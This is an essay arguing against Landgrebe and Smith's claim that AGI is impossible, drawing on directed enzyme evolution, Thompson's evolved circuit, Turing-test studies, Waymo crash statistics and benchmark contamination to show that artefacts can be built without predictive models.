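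| Smallpox vaccine | Edward Jenner protected a boy with cowpox in 1796 | Country people said that dairymaids who had had cowpox did not catch smallpox | Researchers discovered antibodies in 1890 |
| Aspirin | Bayer began to sell it in 1899 | Related substances, including one from willow bark, eased pain and fever but upset the stomach | John Vane showed in 1971 that it stops the body making certain chemical messengers |
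| Aeroplane | The Wright brothers flew in 1903 | They had measured the lift of some 200 small wings in a home-made wind tunnel | Ludwig Prandtl published a usable theory of wings in 1918 |

Newcomen could estimate the force on his piston, because air presses on every square inch with about 15 pounds. But he had no theory of how much work a given amount of heat can do, and his steam engine wasted more than 99 per cent of the energy in its coal. In the 1770s John Smeaton roughly doubled the efficiency of such engines by building a small one and changing one part at a time. Rapaport, who thinks the impossibility argument would abolish science, points out that Landgrebe and Smith themselves give steam engines as an example of systems that resist mathematical analysis.

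Working without a predictive model has also done harm. Boilers often exploded in the nineteenth century, and one explosion, on the Mississippi steamboat *Sultana* in 1865, killed more than a thousand people. Aspirin had been on sale for some eighty years before doctors linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal illness in children recovering from influenza or chickenpox. If a drug harms one patient in 100,000, a trial with 3,000 patients has a 97 per cent chance of missing the harm. Testing can show that something usually works, but it is poor at revealing what happens in rare or new conditions. This is a good argument for the weaker version of the premise.

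The vaccine and the drug are also limited as evidence because developing them meant changing how a complex system behaves, not building one. Jenner's success shows that people can get a result they want from the human body without a model of it, which counts against the coping argument. It is weaker evidence against the emulation argument, which is about making something that does what a brain does.

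Aircraft are a mixed case. Landgrebe and Smith, quoted by Rapaport, say that nobody can model turbulence well enough to compute its flows, although it is "one of the very simplest sorts of complex systems". Yet aircraft fly through it every day. In a Boeing report for the US aviation authority, Barr, Gangsaas and Schaeffer give a probabilistic description of wind and turbulence at low altitude, which they offer as suitable for certifying landing guidance systems by simulation. To make an aircraft strong enough and its controls quick enough, a designer has to know how strong gusts get and how often, but not when the next one will come.

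Aircraft designers use models, but the models are imperfect. *Problem solving and mathematical models*, a textbook chapter from Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, describes the usual method of analysing an aircraft one part at a time, although the parts affect one another. It calls this method "always flawed" but a rational basis for design. A volume from the National Academies Press praises the computer-aided design of the Boeing 777 but warns against expecting the same success everywhere. It lists the Tacoma Narrows bridge and the Ariane rocket among the failures of complex engineering, and argues that success depends largely on how engineers manage uncertainty.

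Some applied science depends almost entirely on a predictive model. In September 2022 NASA's DART spacecraft deliberately hit an asteroid 160 metres across. According to Simon's *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, the asteroid was 7 million miles away and the spacecraft was travelling at 14,000 miles an hour. NASA could not have done this by launching spacecraft until one happened to hit. It needed good predictions of the paths of both bodies, though approximate ones were enough.

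Predicting the effect of the collision was much harder, because it depended on how much rubble would fly off and push the asteroid the other way. But to count the mission as a success, NASA required only that the time the asteroid took to circle a larger one change by at least 73 seconds, and it changed by about 32 minutes.

Whether builders need a predictive model seems to depend largely on how easily they can repeat an attempt. Smeaton could alter his small engine and run it again the same day, while NASA had one spacecraft. Contrary to the engineering premise, trial and error can replace prediction when attempts are easy to repeat and success is easy to recognise.

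### Breeding an enzyme

Subtilisin E is an enzyme from the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* that cuts up proteins. Chemists wanted to use it in dimethylformamide (DMF), a solvent that allows some reactions that don't work in water, but DMF nearly disables it. Chen and Arnold (1993), in *Tuning the activity of an enzyme for unusual environments*, explain that choosing changes to an enzyme by "rational design" is inefficient when nobody properly understands what gives it the desired property. They used random mutation and selection instead.

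Chen and Arnold started with a version of the enzyme that already had four useful changes among its 275 amino acids, the units that make up a protein, and put it through three rounds of the same procedure. They copied most of the enzyme's gene under conditions that caused copying errors, and put the altered copies into bacteria. Each bacterium grew into a colony that released its own version of the enzyme. To keep the bacteria away from the solvent, Chen and Arnold picked up the enzyme on a filter and moved it to a plate containing 35 per cent DMF and casein, a milk protein. Wherever the enzyme still worked, it digested the casein and left a visible halo. They used the gene from the colony with the largest halo to start the next round.

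After three rounds and about 4,000 colonies, they had an enzyme called PC3 with six further changes. The table shows its efficiency on one test substance, with the natural enzyme in water set at 100.

| Version | In water | In 20% DMF | In 40% DMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural enzyme | 100 | 9 | 0.4 |
| Starting version, 4 changes | 655 | 84 | 20 |
| PC3, 10 changes | 721 | 261 | 55 |

In 40 per cent DMF, PC3 was about 130 times as efficient as the natural enzyme, and more than half as efficient as the natural enzyme was in water. On another test substance, in 60 per cent DMF, it was 256 times as efficient as the natural enzyme. In 70 per cent DMF, PC3 made about 15 milligrams of a chain of amino acids, while the natural enzyme made no detectable amount.

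Most of the gain came from the four changes in the starting version, which gave a factor of about 47 in 40 per cent DMF. The three rounds added a factor of almost 3. But the starting changes did not come from a predictive model either. Chen and Arnold, in *Enzyme Engineering for Nonaqueous Solvents*, report finding two of them by the same kind of plate screening. Existing knowledge did help with another. According to *Enzyme engineering for nonaqueous solvents. II. Additive effects of mutations*, researchers already knew that it improved a closely related enzyme.

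Trying every possibility would have been hopeless, because there are about 2 × 10¹⁹ ways to change six of the 271 amino acids that the first four changes left alone, with 19 alternatives at each position. Chen and Arnold needed only 4,000 colonies because they kept the best result of each round and built on it. This method doesn't guarantee the best possible enzyme, and they warn that following a single path may lead to a dead end. In *Directed evolution of subtilisin E in Bacillus subtilis to enhance total activity*, You and Arnold put an enzyme with ten changes through two more generations and found three more useful changes, so PC3 was not a dead end. *The Dawn of Directed Evolution* (List and Kennemur, 2018) calls the 1993 method "revolutionary", and Frances Arnold received half of the 2018 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work of this kind.

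Chen and Arnold could not fully explain their enzyme even after they had made it. They built ten further versions, each with only one of the changes, and found that three of the six new changes did not improve the enzyme's efficiency in 20 per cent DMF. These three may help at higher DMF concentrations or make the enzyme slightly more stable. Or they may have no direct effect on its activity, and survived only because they arose in the same round as a change that helped.

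This is a clear counterexample to the stronger version of the engineering premise. Chen and Arnold set a requirement and met it with an artefact whose behaviour no model had predicted. They did have good models of other things, including how genes specify proteins and how to copy DNA. If the premise refers only to models like these, then builders need to understand only their method, and they can understand a search method without being able to predict what it will find.

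The experiment also shows that selection requires a version of the enzyme that already works to some degree. The natural enzyme was too weak in strong DMF to leave a halo, so Chen and Arnold had to begin screening on plates with only 27 per cent. They could move to 35 per cent once the enzyme had improved.

### A circuit that nobody designed

Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex did something similar with silicon in the mid-1990s. He used a chip made of many small cells, which a user connects by loading a string of ones and zeros, and limited himself to a ten-by-ten corner of it. The circuit had to tell a tone of 1,000 cycles a second from one of 10,000, and signal which it was with a high or low voltage. An engineer would normally use a clock, a regular electronic pulse, to time the incoming waves. Thompson provided no clock, and the cells react in billionths of a second, so it is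 hard to see how they could measure anything so slow.

A computer produced 50 random strings, loaded each one onto the real chip and scored how well the circuit separated the tones. It made the next 50 strings by combining the better ones and adding random changes. After a few thousand generations, one circuit separated the tones perfectly.

To find out how the circuit worked, Thompson disabled its cells one at a time. Disabling most of them had no effect. But a few cells mattered even though no chain of connections led from them to the output. They were probably influencing their neighbours through the power supply or some other physical effect that designers try to avoid. He and his colleague Paul Layzell later explained much, but not all, of the circuit's behaviour.

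Telling two tones apart is an easy engineering task, and a conventional circuit would do it better. But Thompson's circuit has an advantage over the enzyme as an example, because nothing in it was ever alive. Thompson met a requirement by selection alone, using parts that other engineers had designed to be predictable.

The difference between designing a solution and finding one is even sharper in a result from mathematics. *Learning, Social Intelligence and the Turing Test* (Edmonds and Gershenson, 2012) describes a series of limited versions of the halting problem that a learner can solve but that nobody can solve by a general method of design. Landgrebe and Smith compare the impossibility of AGI to the halting problem.

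There are only finitely many programs up to any fixed length, so a finite table could list which of them eventually stop. Some simple program contains the correct table, but no general procedure can produce the right table for every length, because that would solve the halting problem. A learner can start by marking every program "never stops", run them all side by side, and correct an entry whenever a program stops. Eventually every entry will be right and stay right.

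The drawback is that the learner can't generally tell when this has happened. Edmonds and Gershenson think that a purely designed machine will never pass the Turing test, in which it has to convince people in conversation that it is human. They think a machine would first need a long period of learning among people. They agree with Landgrebe and Smith that nobody will design a machine that passes, but they don't infer that nobody can produce one in another way.

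### Simplified conditions

In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith say that engineering succeeds by changing the setting to make up for the limits of physics. Physics provides only very incomplete models of nature, they say, and with small exceptions these suit "artificial or highly idealised settings". Engineers therefore build flat runways, filter the air that goes into an engine and keep computer chips cool. Smith makes the same contrast in the University at Buffalo announcement of the book, where he denies that machines can discover the rules of just any activity in "an open environment", as the brain does every day.

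Much engineering succeeds by simplifying an artefact's surroundings, but this explains only the success of artefacts that have predictive models. The smallpox vaccine had no such model, and it worked in villages and cities all over the world, in people of every age and state of health, without anyone simplifying the surroundings first. In 1980 the World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated.

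Thompson's circuit is better evidence for Landgrebe and Smith. It worked properly only within a range of about ten degrees Celsius, and it performed worse when he loaded it onto another part of the same chip. Selection had fitted it to the conditions of the test, including some that Thompson hadn't thought about. He and Layzell later evolved a more robust circuit by testing candidates on several chips in different conditions. That is a reasonable remedy, but it works only for variations that the tests include.

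A defender could also object that each of these artefacts does only one thing. The vaccine prevents one disease, PC3 speeds up one type of reaction, and the circuit distinguishes two tones. None of these cases shows that anyone has built, without a model, an artefact that does many different things well in changing surroundings. This objection is better than the one about simplified settings, but it rests on experience, so a new example could overturn it, whereas Landgrebe and Smith claim that such an artefact is impossible.

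### Borrowed complexity

A defender may say that directed evolution works because nature has already done the difficult part. Chen and Arnold didn't invent subtilisin, and living bacteria manufactured every version of it. Seven of PC3's ten changes also occur in at least three natural relatives of the enzyme. Chen and Arnold say PC3 isn't entirely new and describe it as a mix of amino acids from different natural enzymes.

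Breeding animals depends on nature even more. In 1959 the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev and his colleagues in Siberia began breeding farmed foxes only for tameness. By the tenth generation, 18 per cent of the pups were eager for human contact, whining for attention and licking people like dogs. By the twentieth it was 35 per cent. The breeders could not have made a fox and had no model of its brain, but they changed how that brain worked in the way they intended.

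The objection is correct about all this, but the engineering premise doesn't rule out borrowing. The premise is that people need a predictive model to meet their requirements, and the fox breeders met theirs without one. Other makers borrow too, such as a carpenter who relies on the strength of oak without knowing how a tree produces it.

If borrowing from life is allowed, people might also build an intelligent artefact partly from living material. Schulz and Hastings mention DishBrain, a 2022 experiment in which about 800,000 human nerve cells in a dish learned to play the computer game *Pong* through artificial feedback. Playing *Pong* is far simpler than conversation, and Landgrebe and Smith would not call the dish a machine. They could accept such artefacts and restrict their conclusion to computers, but they would then need to explain why computers in particular require a model.

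Thompson's circuit seems to have drawn on the physics of its silicon, much as the enzyme drew on biology. An ordinary digital computer can't do this, because its designers made sure that slight physical differences between chips don't affect the results. A program therefore has less to draw on than a circuit or an enzyme, but it can still draw on records of what people have said and done, which engineers use to train neural networks.

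### Whether machines can evolve

Schulz and Hastings agree with Landgrebe and Smith that nobody can engineer an entire artificial brain. They propose a different route, in which people make artefacts that copy themselves with small variations and whose descendants evolve. To show that the idea makes sense, they imagine an ancient civilisation of inorganic beings whose engineers built simple self-copying cells. Some of the cells drifted to Earth, frozen in rock or ice, and evolved into human beings. Schulz and Hastings think this highly improbable, but if it had happened, people would be the descendants of machines.

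Much then depends on what counts as a machine. Schulz and Hastings define it as a thing with many specialised parts that serves a purpose and either is an artefact or has evolved from one. Landgrebe and Smith, who count only planned logic systems as machines, reply that a machine always remains a machine. They argue that engineers build it from a model with a fixed set of possible states, so it can't have evolutionary properties. They also think the story about the cells is close to science fiction.

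Landgrebe and Smith's reply may be right about the first generation. But nobody engineers the thousandth generation, which is shaped by copying errors and selection. Its members might not count as machines in Landgrebe and Smith's sense, but they would still exist, like the out-of-control reactor. Schulz and Hastings similarly argue that an intelligent artificial system would almost by definition be unpredictable, but that this doesn't make it impossible to create.

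Kirill Krinkin, another contributor to the issue, accepts that an isolated AGI is impossible and hopes instead that people and machines will evolve together. Landgrebe and Smith agree that technology lets people do more, but they reject the idea that machines can evolve, arguing that logic systems can't emulate an evolutionary process. In reply to a third contributor, they say that nobody could engineer such a process because nobody has a mathematical model of how evolution works.

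That last argument relies on the engineering premise again, and Thompson's experiment counts directly against it. His computer copied strings with variations and kept the better ones. Like a pigeon breeder, he didn't need a model of how species arise in nature. The number of possible states was fixed but huge, about 10⁵⁴², because there were 1,800 ones and zeros to set. Living things also use a fixed alphabet, the four letters of DNA.

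Landgrebe and Smith can fairly answer that this is a very limited form of evolution. Thompson chose the goal, the chip and the length of the strings, and the process stopped producing anything new once it had solved the problem. Life on Earth has kept producing new kinds of organism for more than three billion years, partly because organisms are part of one another's environment and keep creating new problems for one another. Nobody has shown that evolution inside a computer can match this. But a builder who wants a particular ability needs only enough evolution to produce it.

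### Natural selection as a maker

Natural selection produced brains "without any explicit design", as Schulz and Hastings put it. By itself, this is not a counterexample to the engineering premise, and neither is having children, because nobody set requirements for the human brain. A river can carve a natural bridge that people can walk across, but this doesn't show that anyone could build bridges without knowing about loads.

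Natural selection shows that variation and selection can produce intelligence without anyone understanding it. Chen and Arnold's enzyme and Thompson's circuit show that people can direct variation and selection towards their own goals. Together, these facts remove the general reason for thinking that a predictive model must come first, though neither shows that people could direct the process all the way to intelligence.

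Serious practical reasons for doubt remain. Natural selection worked on enormous numbers of animals over hundreds of millions of years, while Chen and Arnold needed three rounds and had a quick, reliable test. Nobody has a test for intelligence as simple as measuring a halo, and breeders get what they test for. Someone who bred crows by testing every generation on the same puzzle would get crows that were good at that puzzle, but might learn little about how they would handle a new one.

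*Your Book Review*, published on Astral Codex Ten, draws a different lesson from the book, suggesting that complexity may stop us from guaranteeing that an AI is safe, but not from building one. It remarks that "we build stuff we don't understand all the time." This fits the historical record better than the engineering premise does. Newcomen's successors built engines that worked but sometimes exploded, and Bayer sold a drug that relieved pain but occasionally harmed children.

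Landgrebe himself has described the design of AI systems as something close to trial and error. In a 2022 paper on AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, he compared the method to alchemy. He wrote that its designers choose the data and the structure of the network by rules of thumb "until a design emerges that can tackle the problem". He also called the result an achievement "at the very apex of human culture".

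## What trained AI systems show about the objection

The evidence for the proves-too-much objection is that people and animals cope with complex systems without adequate and synoptic models, so the objection would hold even if nobody had ever built a computer. But it doesn't rule out the narrower premise that no *machine* can cope with a complex system without such a model. AI systems provide a way to test that premise.

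A success counts for more than a failure here, because a single machine that coped with a single complex system about as well as people do would show that at least one of the two premises is false. Either an adequate model of that system exists, which the impossibility premise rules out, or the machine copes without one, which the narrower premise rules out. This holds even if the machine is not an AGI.

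We can learn much less from a failure than from a success. An adult who gives up on Finnish may have found its fifteen cases too hard, or she may have had a bad teacher. Similarly, a chatbot that loses track of a conversation may have had the wrong training, so its failure doesn't show that complexity was the obstacle.

### Training instead of specifying

To make a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, engineers choose a neural network's structure, a huge body of text to train it on, and a measure of error. The network processes text as *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a probability. Suppose the training text contains "The dog barked", and the network gives "barked" a probability of 0.2 after "The dog". The usual measure of error is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, which is 1.61. A standard calculation shows which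 way to adjust each of the network's billions of settings to reduce the error. If a small adjustment raises the probability to 0.25, the error falls to 1.39.

The computer repeats this over trillions of tokens. In later stages, engineers also reinforce answers that people prefer or that pass an automatic check, such as a test of whether a program runs correctly.

No one writes down how to console a friend or find a fault in a program. The engineers specify the measure of error, then test the network to find out what it can do. This resembles Chen and Arnold's search for a better enzyme, except that training calculates which way to change the settings, whereas their search relied on random mutations. It also fits Landgrebe's own comparison of network design to alchemy.

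Landgrebe and Smith object that such programs only compute what their settings make them compute, and that people are as responsible for the output as they were for Cologne Cathedral. But the masons who finished the cathedral's front in the nineteenth century worked from a medieval drawing, and the people who train a language model have no comparable plan of its answers. They may deserve the credit for what the model does, but they did not need to foresee it in order to train the model.

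A defender of the engineering premise could say that the network is a mathematical model of its own behaviour, since running it shows exactly what it will do. But this model exists only after training, so the engineers can't have needed it to build the network. And if being able to run a program counts as having a predictive model of it, then every program meets the premise's requirement, including any that could cope as well as people.

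### Open conversation

In 2019 Landgrebe and Smith argued that it is mathematically impossible to program a machine to master human dialogue "in its full generality". They said that machine learning had worked for translation, but that nobody could extend it to dialogue except in highly restricted contexts. In their book, they treat mastery of language as both necessary and sufficient for AGI (p. 217, quoted in Rapaport).

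In the standard Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then decides which is the person. In earlier tests of this kind, judges correctly identified older language models more than 90 per cent of the time. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, report that newer models did much better. They ran 1,023 games of up to five minutes and 396 of fifteen minutes. Some models received only basic instructions, while others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

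| Machine | Judged human, 5-minute games | Judged human, 15-minute games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa 3.1 with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa 3.1 without persona | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |

Judges who cannot tell a machine from a person will pick the machine as the human about half the time. When GPT-4.5 adopted a persona, judges picked it significantly more often than they picked the real person.

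The persona clearly mattered, and people had written it. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) instead had ChatGPT 5.2 write its own role instructions, giving it the same description of the game that the human players received. They tested it in Finnish, which is scarcer than English in training text and differs a good deal between formal and everyday use. They preregistered a prediction that judges would do better than chance.

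In 36 games lasting between 30 and 100 minutes, the judges' final verdict was right 17 times, wrong 16 times, and undecided three times. They did worst when they relied on language, for example by taking slang as a sign of a human writer.

The study is small, and its result is compatible with judges being able to pick out the human about two times in three. Judges asked only about five questions each, so the games were less demanding than their length suggests. The researchers also had the model match the length of the other player's answers. Segersven and Henttonen mention an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a language model got the slang and the facts right, but its answers about fear and the discipline of training were unconvincing.

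These results undermine Landgrebe and Smith's argument that conversations can go in too many directions for anyone to collect the training examples. The judges could ask whatever they liked, and the models conversed well enough to pass as people even though nobody had collected examples of those particular conversations in advance. The number of directions a conversation can take therefore doesn't prevent training, at least for short conversations.

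But passing as human for 15 minutes is much less than mastering language. Someone can pass as a doctor in casual conversation without being able to treat patients. Judges made small talk in 61 per cent of Jones and Bergen's five-minute games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. They were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or tried to override the model's instructions.

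*Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between "friendly conversation" and "aggressive probing" by experts. A system may pass a test based on friendly conversation but fail when experts probe it. Although Rapaport rejects the impossibility argument, he thinks that language models may not be intelligent and that people can't rely on their answers.

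Landgrebe and Smith also say that no chatbot can keep up a conversation that meets a person's psychologically demanding needs. None of these tests examined such conversations. A widow, for example, may want to talk about her husband every week for a year with a listener who remembers what she said months earlier. The tests therefore don't refute the general claim about dialogue, but far fewer kinds of conversation can safely be ruled out for machines than in 2019.

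### Driving in traffic

Driving is a better test of coping, because a fluent answer can't mask a mistake such as misjudging a cyclist. Waymo, an American company, runs driverless taxis in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. By the end of June 2026, they had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. It adjusts the human figures to reflect where in each city its cars drive most and, for injury crashes, to account for those that people don't report to the police.

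| Type of crash | Expected at human rates | Waymo's cars | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | 82% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury in a collision between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury when one vehicle runs into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Chance is unlikely to explain differences this large. If the human rates are exact, the usual formula for counts gives 95 per cent confidence intervals of roughly 79 to 85 per cent for the reduction in injury crashes and roughly 85 to 99 per cent for the reduction in serious-injury crashes. The second interval is wider because it is based on only three crashes. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study by Waymo researchers, found a 96 per cent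 reduction in injury crashes at intersections over the first 56.7 million miles, with an interval from 87 to 99 per cent.

Insurance claims show a similar pattern. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an analysis of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers, and 90 per cent fewer than people driving the newest cars, which have more safety features. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) examines crashes from every company that reports driverless crashes to the American regulator. It compares the mix of crash types rather than crash rates, but its results also favour driverless cars.

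The comparison has limits. It leaves out motorways and covers cities that get hardly any snow. The average human driver is also a fairly low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Waymo says it can't calculate a rate for sober drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The cars also have some human help, because staff can advise them remotely in confusing situations.

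Waymo's cars don't have the proof-like reliability that Landgrebe and Smith demand on page 179. They are in an injury crash about once every 1.5 million miles, though they aren't always at fault. Human drivers in the same places are in one about every 265,000 miles. If falling short of proof disqualifies the cars, it also disqualifies human drivers, who fall further short.

City traffic is a complex system by any of Landgrebe and Smith's criteria. It consists largely of people, who change their minds and react to one another. The two premises therefore cannot both be true of city traffic. Either traffic has a model adequate for driving at least as safely as people do, or a machine can drive that safely without one.

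Waymo chose the cities, and a defender might answer that this simplified the conditions, but Waymo didn't control how pedestrians behaved there. An overall crash rate can't show what a car would do in Landgrebe and Smith's example of the child and the flock of birds, but it does cover a great many situations that no engineer listed in advance. Seven pedestrians were injured where human drivers would have injured about 93, which is not what one would expect if the cars regularly failed in unlisted situations.

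A defender's better answer is that a self-driving taxi can't look after a child, so driving is still narrow AI. This is true, but it gives up the premise that a machine must fail with *any* complex system it cannot adequately model. The defender is left claiming that no single machine will cope with as many kinds of situation as a person does.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) include practical intelligence in that breadth. They say it works below the level of consciousness and that nobody could ever supply training data for it. Yet experienced drivers do much of their steering and braking without thinking about it, so engineers seem to have found training data for at least one practical skill, driving.

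### The dispute over benchmarks

In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith respond to a different kind of evidence, the rising scores of language models on *benchmarks*, or standard sets of test questions. Their main example is SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real problems from public software projects. A model has to repair the software, and the repair is checked with the project's own tests. The best systems scored nearly 80 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a selection of the problems that people had checked.

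In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting these scores. It had audited 138 problems that a strong model had not solved consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. It also found that leading models could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, a strong sign that the solutions had been in their training text. Leading models at first scored only about 23 per cent on SWE-bench Pro, which uses private software to limit such leaks. Landgrebe and Smith point out that its tasks are also longer and harder, so leaks don't account for the whole difference.

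Remembering the solution inflates a model's score, but some of the flawed tests lowered scores by rejecting solutions that worked. The 59.4 per cent figure doesn't describe the benchmark as a whole, because OpenAI had picked problems that a strong model found difficult.

Landgrebe and Smith have similar complaints about other tests. When researchers hid a wrong option from a multiple-choice question, some models could guess it, which is hard to explain unless they had been trained on the question. On Chatbot Arena, where the public votes for the better of two anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. These problems illustrate Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

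They conclude that the audits weaken the evidence for general intelligence but don't "by themselves supply an empirical case against its possibility". They also accept that models still achieve measurable, if more modest, results on tests designed to prevent leaks. Their conclusion is right, so the impossibility claim has to rest on the theoretical argument.

Leaked test data can't explain the driving results, because the cars are tested in traffic that hadn't happened when their training data was collected. Landgrebe and Smith call for tests that use data held out of training, that change continuously and that developers cannot game. City driving comes close to meeting all these conditions. A company can reduce its crashes mainly by making its cars drive better, though it could also improve its figures by choosing easier streets, which is why the adjustment for location matters.

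The evidence from long software tasks is mixed. Landgrebe and Smith say that AI-written code has a high error rate, costs more to maintain and too often causes failures. They cite outages at Amazon in March 2026. In a footnote, they add that language models are "very effective and efficient" in this work if people carefully review the output.

By late 2026, AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in many steps, often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, though they still need supervision.

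Small weaknesses compound over many steps, so agents that regularly finish long jobs must be catching many of their own mistakes, much as speakers repair misunderstandings. This is unusually easy in software, where a program that doesn't work often produces an error message within seconds, whereas someone running a school may wait years to learn that a decision was wrong.

### Sequences absent from training

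Landgrebe and Smith end by predicting that well-designed tests will show that machines cannot "cope with token sequences that are absent from their training material". Shortly before this, they say they are confident that developers will learn to optimise for any test of reliability in changing conditions. If they are right, it is hard to see who could carry out the tests they have in mind.

Taken literally, the prediction is already false. If a writer has only ten sensible choices for each token, there are 10²⁰ possible passages of twenty tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, so at most about one in seven million of those passages could have appeared in its training text. Nearly every fairly long message that someone types to a chatbot is new in this sense, and chatbots routinely answer such messages.

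The prediction must be about sequences of a new *kind*, and there must be some way to tell which kinds are new other than seeing whether the machine fails. Landgrebe and Smith say that the failure is already obvious from *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper in which Shojaee and colleagues gave models puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Beyond a certain number of discs, the models failed completely.

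Failing at the Tower of Hanoi was a real weakness in the models of the time, but it is odd evidence for an argument about complexity. The puzzle has a few fixed rules and no surroundings, so it is a logic system. It is also very well known and was surely in the models' training data. The difficulty was the length of the solution, since ten discs take at least 1,023 moves, and many people would lose their place too.

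Open problems in mathematics are a better test of novelty. If a machine solves one, leaked answers can't explain its success, because the training text can't contain a proof that nobody has found. A fluent style can't explain it either, because style doesn't affect whether a proof-checking program accepts a proof.

Such a machine has no doubt read thousands of other proofs and recombined their methods, but this would not help Landgrebe and Smith show that it lacks intelligence, because mathematicians also learn their methods from other people's proofs. Scheler's definition requires a sudden solution. If a machine that searches for days fails that requirement, then a mathematician who works on a theorem for seven years also shows no intelligence in proving it.

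A new proof by a machine is therefore strong evidence against the claim that machines can only repeat what was in their training. It is much weaker evidence against the claim about complex systems, because mathematics is not a complex environment. Unlike a teacher with a restless class, someone working on a proof has definitions that stay the same, loses only time when an attempt fails, and can use a checker to find out for certain whether the finished proof is correct.

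### New cases and small mistakes

AlphaFold gives Landgrebe and Smith a better example of trouble with new cases than the Tower of Hanoi does. They say it predicts the shapes of proteins very well when researchers already know the structure of related ones, but less well for families in which nobody has worked out any structure. This supports the modest claim that a trained system becomes less reliable as cases get further from its training. It doesn't show that machines must fail on new cases, since a system can do less well without failing. People can't see the shape of an unfamiliar protein either, and have to find it through very slow X-ray experiments.

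Even a low error rate could rule a machine out of some jobs. Looking after children in a playground, one of the tasks that Landgrebe and Smith say no machine will manage, takes hundreds of small judgements in an afternoon. This problem can be easy to miss when a machine scores 97 per cent on a test that includes each question only once. If its errors are random, the machine has only about a one in twenty chance of getting a hundred judgements right in a row.

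But the same arithmetic applies to a childminder, who manages because most of her mistakes are small and she notices them in time. The relevant comparison is between how often a machine's mistakes would do harm and how often hers do. Crash records can be used to make that comparison for driving, but none of the tests of conversation or software can be used to make it for supervising children in a playground.
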